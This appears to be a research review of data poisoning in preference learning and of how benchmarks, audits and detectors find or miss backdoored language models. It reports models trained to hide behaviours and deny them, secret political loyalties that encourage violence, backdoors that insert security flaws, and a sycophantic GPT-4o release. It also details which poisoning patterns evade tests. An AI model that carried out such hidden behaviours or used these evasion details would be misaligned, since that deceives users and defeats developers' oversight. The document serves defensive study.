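*On Algorithmic Robustness of Corrupted Markov Chains* (Gaitonde and Mossel, 2025) studies corruption in Markov chains, where each state depends on the previous one. If the transitions out of every state change by at most a small amount, earlier results show that the long-run distribution shifts by at most roughly that amount divided by the spectral gap, which is small for chains that mix slowly. But if even one state's transitions can be changed arbitrarily, the chain can become trapped there.

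The proposed remedy is to restart the process occasionally from a fixed distribution, as Google's PageRank algorithm does. If the annotator's mood were reset at random with probability 10% at each step, the share of refusals preferred would settle at about 34% instead of zero. This example is favourable to the method because the restart distribution exactly matches the true long-run distribution. In general, the two need only be roughly similar.

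### When the model chooses what people compare

Suppose a developer collects 20 comparisons between a refusing and a compliant style of answer, keeps the winner, and spends the next 9,980 comparisons refining it. Honest labellers prefer the refusing style 16 times. If an attacker flips seven of those labels, the compliant style wins by 11 to 9, and no later comparison tests that choice. If all 10,000 comparisons were a fixed set on the same question, seven flips would hardly change the result. Poisoned SFT data can similarly help a later DPO attack, but when comparisons are collected sequentially, every round depends on earlier ones.

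Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, analyse a formal version of this problem. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner sees a prompt $x_t$, chooses two answers $a_t$ and $b_t$, and receives a label. The true reward $r_t(y)$ of an answer $y$ in round $t$ is linear in $d$ known features. The attacker sees the two answers and the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most $C$ labels in total. This limit is the corruption budget. The learner's regret is the reward it gives up compared with always choosing the best answer $a_t^*$:

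$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\big[r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(a_t)\big] + \big[r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(b_t)\big]\Big)$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round approaches zero. Di and colleagues proved that every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T + dC}{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning without an attacker and the second is the cost of corruption. The table gives both for ten features with 1% of comparisons corrupted, leaving out constants and $\kappa$.

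| Rounds | Corrupted comparisons | Learning term, d√T | Corruption term, dC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The terms are equal at 10,000 rounds. Beyond that, a constant 1% of bad labels adds more to the loss than the difficulty of learning does, and the average loss per round stops falling. Zhang and colleagues' offline bound also contained the product of the number of features and the corrupted fraction.

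As with Mandal and colleagues' method, the bound is worst when it must cover comparisons on which honest labellers almost all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $1/\kappa$ is about 405 if rewards run from $-3$ to 3. A second algorithm from Di and colleagues removes $1/\kappa$ from the main learning term in its regret bound, but not from the corruption term, because an attacker can save label flips for these near-unanimous comparisons.

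*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) also allows for labels that arrive late. The regret bound becomes $d(\sqrt T + C + D)$, again up to constants and logarithms. For random delays, $D$ is the average delay, so an average of 100 rounds adds 1,000 to the bound in the example with 10,000 rounds. If an attacker controls the delays, $D$ is the square root of the total delay, so the same total adds 10,000.

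### Giving less weight to unfamiliar comparisons

Di and colleagues' algorithm comes close to the lower bound by discounting labels on comparisons unlike those it has already seen. Let $\phi_i$ be the difference in features between the two answers in round $i$, and let the matrix $\Sigma_i$ summarise earlier comparisons. The uncertainty of a comparison and the weight of its label are

$$u_i = \sqrt{\phi_i^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}\phi_i}, \qquad w_i = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{u_i}\right\}$$

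where $\alpha$ is now a threshold that the developer sets. A flipped label distorts the reward estimate by an amount proportional to $w_iu_i$, which never exceeds $\alpha$. All $C$ flips together contribute at most $\alpha C$. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt d/C$ (again leaving out $\kappa$) limits this to $\sqrt d$, about the size of the ordinary sampling error.

The standard analysis bounds regret by the estimation error times $\sqrt{dT}$. With weights, this product is $d\sqrt T$, and the bound gains a $dC$ term because the algorithm learns more slowly from discounted labels. Without weights, each flip on an unfamiliar comparison can change the estimate substantially, so the error can grow with $C$ and the bound includes a factor of $C\sqrt T$.

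With ten features and a budget of 100 flips, $\alpha$ is about 0.03, so the first label in an unfamiliar direction gets about 3% of full weight. If every feature difference has length 1 and $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix, labels in that direction reach full weight only after about 1,900 comparisons.

As in the offline setting, the developer must set the corruption level in advance, and the guarantee fails completely if the attacker makes more flips than that. Allowing for $\sqrt T$ flips in $T$ comparisons does not change the order of the regret on clean data, but $\sqrt T$ is 1% of 10,000 comparisons and only 0.1% of a million. Di and colleagues cite a proof, for a related problem, that no algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data can also guarantee that average loss falls under substantially more corruption.

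### The cost of ignoring the errors

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (March 2026), Shi, Liang and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted learning when $M$ sources label every comparison. Their budget $\omega$ limits how far each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, summed over $K$ rounds, rather than how many labels are flipped. A budget of 100 allows a shift of one percentage point in each of 10,000 rounds, or the reversal of labels in about 172 comparisons on which 79% of honest labellers would agree.

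They report that unweighted regression, with a margin of error that allows only for random noise, can suffer regret of order

$$\min(\omega\sqrt K,\ K)$$

With a budget of 100 over 10,000 rounds, both quantities are 10,000. Regret can then be proportional to the number of rounds, so the learner's average performance may not improve. If the learner knows how its environment responds to actions, the weighted method's regret is of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, leaving out the number of features, where $K$ is the number of rounds, $M$ is the number of sources and $\omega$ is the budget. This expression equals 200 with one source and 150 with four, because more sources reduce random error but not a bias that they all share.

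No learner can avoid the part of the regret proportional to $\omega$. Suppose one of two options is better by $\omega/K$, here one percentage point, and the sources hide the difference by choosing between them at random. Averaged over the two cases of which option is better, any learner picks the wrong one half the time, so its total regret averages $\omega/2$.

The result for unweighted regression has weaker support. Shi and colleagues reduce the problem to a one-step linear bandit and take the key lower bound from earlier bandit papers, without constructing the damaging sequence of labels themselves. The result also describes a worst case, and a steady one-point shift could do much less harm.

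### How far this applies to language models

The bounds for dueling bandits assume that rewards are linear in known features, an assumption that fails when all of a language model's parameters are trained. One theorem from Shi and colleagues covers nonlinear models by replacing the number of features with the eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which the earlier ones never determine the outcome of the next. The theorem is informative only if this dimension multiplied by $\omega$ is well below the number of rounds. These algorithms also seek out uncertain comparisons, whereas a developer who samples answers from the current model may never see the comparisons that would reveal an early mistake.

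Di and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic data. Some of the language-model experiments described earlier contain part of the feedback loop. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained a model on its own selected answers for three rounds, but the same poisoned reward model scored every round, so no new human labels depended on the altered behaviour. Hillel and colleagues' attackers voted on the model's own answers, but each run trained on a fixed set of ratings.

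A more direct test would flip labels only in the first of several rounds, then collect honest comparisons of the changed model's answers in the later rounds. Comparing the result with that of a run that spreads the same number of flips over all the rounds would show whether early corruption does lasting damage or later labels correct it.

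## Whether aggregate benchmarks detect the change

Developers test a new model before releasing it, so they may notice the effects of poisoned data even if they didn't suspect the data was poisoned. Many of these tests produce averages. A capability benchmark might give a model's accuracy on science questions, and a safety benchmark often gives one refusal rate for many kinds of harmful request. Other tests measure one behaviour at a time.

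### Capability scores

In a 2026 post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a few hundred models that they had backdoored through supervised fine-tuning. When the trigger was present, some complied with harmful requests and others changed the sentiment of their answers. The researchers compared the accuracy of these models with that of models fine-tuned on clean data. On three benchmarks of common sense and school science, the differences were mostly close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, they ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points, so some poisoned models scored higher than their clean counterparts.

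Even comparing a poisoned model's output probabilities with the original's, a much finer test than a benchmark score, may show little. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to encourage violence and other extreme acts, but only when a user's extreme views would benefit a particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. On ordinary conversations, their KL divergence from the original models was below 0.006 nats. However, the training penalised this divergence, and an attacker who controls only the data could not add such a penalty.

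### How an average hides a slice

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts. Poisoning then makes it comply with every request on one subject, which accounts for 0.5% of those prompts. The average refusal rate falls to $0.98 \times 0.995$, or about 97.5%.

A developer who tests the old and new models on separate random samples needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

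prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% significance level. Here that is about 14,000. The table gives the same calculation for other slices, along with the chance that a random sample of 500 prompts contains nothing from the slice.

| Slice, as a share of harmful prompts | New average | Prompts needed per model | Chance that 500 prompts miss the slice |
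|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.1% | 270 | almost 0 |
| 2% | 96.0% | 1,200 | 0.004% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 4,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 97.5% | 14,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 97.9% | 330,000 | 61% |

Five prompts on the affected subject would expose the failure, but it is hard to know which subject to test. The poisoned model would comply with all five. If the original model refused each such request independently 98% of the time, it would comply with all five only about three times in a billion.

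If the behaviour depends on a trigger, a benchmark may contain no prompts with that trigger, and adding more prompts without it will not reveal the behaviour. This is consistent with the high stealth scores in *POISONBENCH* and with Sanderson and colleagues' models, which almost never failed without the trigger.

### When averages do fall

Broad damage is much easier to detect. In *RLHFPoison*, random flips raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%. By the formula above, about 370 prompts per model would be enough to detect that rise.

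Training on data designed to cause broad misalignment often lowers average scores on other measures too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets and scored the 104 resulting models on eight behaviours. The share of coherent answers fell by an average of 11 to 27 percentage points in six of the eight models, and two lost more than 5 points on capability tests. Far more of the data was corrupt than in a typical poisoning attack, so the results don't show how much corruption it takes to change an average.

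A fall in the average also doesn't identify its cause, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too.

### Models with the same score

The November 2026 benchmark was designed to test how much a single misalignment rate leaves out. Its 3,202 test items cover deception, discrimination, sycophancy, hallucination, dangerous content and three other behaviours, with about 400 items for each. The researchers excluded items on the same subject as a model's training data. If a model showed behaviour $b$ at a rate $r_b$ before fine-tuning and $r'_b$ afterwards, the score for that behaviour is

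$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means that every answer counted now shows the behaviour.

They compared these scores with the usual single rate, which is the share of answers to eight open-ended questions that a judge classes as misaligned. The single rate was a good guide to the overall amount of change. Its correlation with the average of the eight scores was 0.84, and this rose to 0.90 when the rate was calculated from 56 questions instead of eight.

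The single rate was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with matching single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median largest difference within a pair was 0.28, four times the difference produced by only resampling the test items for one model.

A single rate of zero could also hide a change. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions but scored 0.18 on discrimination. Models trained on one set of misaligned maths answers also averaged 0.00 but scored 0.31 on deception. That deception score looks larger than the change in behaviour. The original models already gave deceptive answers to 46–70% of the deception items, so a score of 0.31 corresponds to an increase of roughly 9 to 17 percentage points.

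Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The single rate also describes a model after fine-tuning, while the eight scores describe a change, which could explain a little of the disagreement. But most of the large gaps between matched pairs were in deception, the behaviour a developer relying on the single rate would be least likely to notice.

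### Safety measures that disagree

Two measures of what seems to be the same behaviour can also move in opposite directions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data, then tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sets. One automated judge, Llama Guard, checked whether each answer was harmful, and another checked whether the model had complied.

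When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general instructions, its harmfulness score fell between the first and fifth passes while its compliance score rose overall. The judges that gave these scores could both be right, since a model can respond to a harmful request without giving dangerous information. But developers who saw only one score would draw opposite conclusions depending on which one it was.

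The result also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of prompts and more on another.

Training on multiple-choice science questions led Qwen3 4B to answer many safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, wrongly classed many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The version with the best science accuracy had a measured harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety.

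Even if both judges were perfect, a test with 1,840 random prompts could detect a complete loss of refusal only on slices of about 1.5% or more.

### A changed feedback signal at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had changed the feedback itself, so this was not a case of poisoning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

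OpenAI's tests before release gave conflicting results. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, "generally looked good". Users also seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which give it to some users and compare their reactions. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

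OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update because of positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The change affected ordinary conversations, so dilution does not explain this failure. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among the results that A/B tests measure, and the new reward came from the same kind of vote. If users vote for flattery, training on their votes produces more of it, and a test that counts votes then records an improvement. Testing on more users would have made the result more precise without changing its direction.

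OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it will block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It did not publish the scores from its original evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained an early sign of the problem.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer can learn much more from the same prompts by comparing the two models' answers to each one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) do this in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, using a version of McNemar's statistical test. They developed it to check whether compressing a model had damaged it, but it applies to any two versions of a model.

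The test uses only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. Let $b$ be the number on which only the old model succeeds and $c$ the number on which only the new one does. If the models are equally good, each of these prompts is equally likely to count towards $b$ or $c$. With five such prompts, the chance that the new model fails on all of them is 1 in 32, so that result is already significant at the 5% level.

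In the example with a 0.5% slice, if nothing else changed, about 1,400 prompts would give an 80% chance of finding at least five such changes. Retraining usually changes some other answers too. If $f$ is the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ and $\delta$ is the fall in the average, the chance of detecting the fall with $N$ prompts is approximately

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \delta\sqrt{N/f}\right)$$

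where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If another 2% of results change at random, half of them in each direction, the test needs about 6,400 prompts. A test for a fall with separate samples would need about 11,000.

In their experiments, Kübler and colleagues could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3 percentage points to real degradation. They also recommend leaving out prompts whose results are unlikely to change, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half. With poisoned data, this could remove the prompts that would reveal the attack, because the attacker may be targeting requests that the old model firmly refuses, and those results look unlikely to change.

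The test also measures only the net change. If a new model starts complying with one kind of dangerous request but refuses more of another, $b$ and $c$ can be equal. It is worth reading the changed answers even when the test detects no change, because a reader would notice seven new failures on the same subject regardless of improvements elsewhere.

Results by category can reveal a failure without anyone having to read the answers. SORRY-Bench, one of the four sources of prompts that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, has 440 prompts in 44 categories, or about ten per category. If the model stopped refusing prompts in one category, its overall refusal rate would fall by only 2.2 percentage points, but its refusal rate in that category would fall to zero. Checking 44 categories makes a false alarm more likely. Even so, if the normal refusal rate is 98%, three compliant answers out of ten would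 be statistically significant after correcting for the number of categories.

Categories help much less when they don't match the affected subject. If that subject made up only a tenth of a category, ten random prompts from the category would include none about it 35% of the time. A single compliant answer would be weak evidence of damage, because an undamaged model would give at least one in 18% of such tests.

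### What auditors know in advance

An audit searches a finished model for hidden behaviour that its developers may not have thought to test for. Lamerton and Roger measured how much the result depends on what the auditor already knows. They tried five prompting methods to draw out a secret loyalty planted in the model, including asking direct questions and starting the model's answer for it. None succeeded when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user would activate the behaviour.

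When the auditor instead knew which politician the model favoured, the best result was 17%, or five of 30 answers. With both pieces of information, an automated auditor produced the behaviour in 40–50% of its 20 conversations with each model. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations before its loyalty training, so an auditor who knows both things needs a model without that training for comparison.

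Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones so that they made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data, and asked a language model to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for signs of concern. It gave the top rating to seven, five and three conversations respectively, of which five, three and one were poisoned. The samples should have contained about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, so the model probably missed more than half of them. Finding even one could still prompt an investigation.

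These conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, so they are relatively easy to notice. In *Insider Training* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tried to filter out data that subtly promoted a country or an animal, but found it difficult to detect consistently without also flagging many harmless examples.

Auditors do better when a planted behaviour appears in ordinary conversation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The investigator did not know which behaviours to look for, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses about a model was correct. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

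The investigator identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 chat-only attempts, but it rarely identified another model's habit of praising Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation raised success on versions of that second model to 14 or 15 out of 16. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and these led the investigator to the behaviour.

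The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. It averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then received preference training against admitting it. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a clean model.

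### False alarms

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tested whether an auditing model could detect a backdoored model, which inserted security flaws into its work when it inferred that it was working alongside other AI agents. The researchers gave the auditor samples of outputs from this model and from a clean one, and asked whether each had a hidden policy. The auditor came close to flagging every model, and an audit that does so detects every backdoor but can't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

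Other methods test the model itself. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as prompts to try to set off a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes from fine-tuning in a suspect model with those in clean models.

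| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an auditing model | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| Feeding answers back | 2.2% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Comparing weights | 50 of 50 models | 2 of 6 models, or 0 of 6 after rescaling |

The auditing model's answer was almost useless because it flagged nearly everything as suspicious. Comparing the backdoored model's behaviour on the same tasks in different settings was more promising, but the researchers tested this on only one backdoored model and one clean one.

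Feeding answers back rarely produces a false alarm on a single attempt, but the risk grows with repeated attempts. At the average rates in the table, 74 attempts would give an 80% chance of setting off a backdoor and a 12% chance of a false alarm on a clean model. The method did worse than average on Llama 3.2, where it found the backdoor once in 190 attempts and gave two false alarms in 193 attempts on the clean version.

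The scanner has the best record of the methods that need no advance information. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a true rate of up to about 21% would be compatible with this result. Even with a 5% rate, about 85% of the scanner's alarms would be false if one model in a hundred were poisoned. Its 88% detection rate applies only to backdoors that always produce the same output. For backdoors that produced varied insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested, but not all.

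Both false alarms in the weight comparison came from clean models trained with a lower learning rate than the others, and both disappeared when the weight changes were rescaled. A developer would therefore need clean models trained similarly to the model being tested, or a reliable way to correct for differences in training. On Qwen, the alarm threshold depended on a single clean model.

### Looking inside the model

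A model's internal activity can reveal a backdoor that doesn't show in its ordinary answers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns to imitate normal processing, but its training prompts contain nothing related to the trigger. They then run both models on 5,180 other prompts in 518 groups and rank the groups by how much the models still differ.

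The method tended to rank prompts close to the trigger near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.31, it scored 0.88 and 0.91 for two Llama 2 models with jailbreak backdoors planted through preference data. It was less successful on a model that responded to a deployment tag, scoring 0.40 against 0.17 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues used a language model to write the prompts. They did not tell it about any backdoor, but they asked it for a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method could do worse on a collection that had none. It also only ranks prompts, so someone still has to judge whether the highest-ranked ones point to a problem.

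*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an AUC above 99% for probes that detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. Such a probe could raise an alarm while the model is in use, but it needs the trigger to be present and does not help a developer find the trigger beforehand.

Knowing what a backdoor does is not enough to find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the attacker's aim and had access to the model's weights. Two methods searched for text that would produce the unwanted behaviour. They found other strings that broke the model's refusals, but never recovered the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each candidate disturbed the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

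The search did show that the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak in general. A developer who compared them with a clean model on standard jailbreaks might have noticed the damage without finding the trigger. A more careful attack might not leave this side effect. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of detectors with high accuracy on standard tests depended largely on how intensively the model had trained on the poisoned data.
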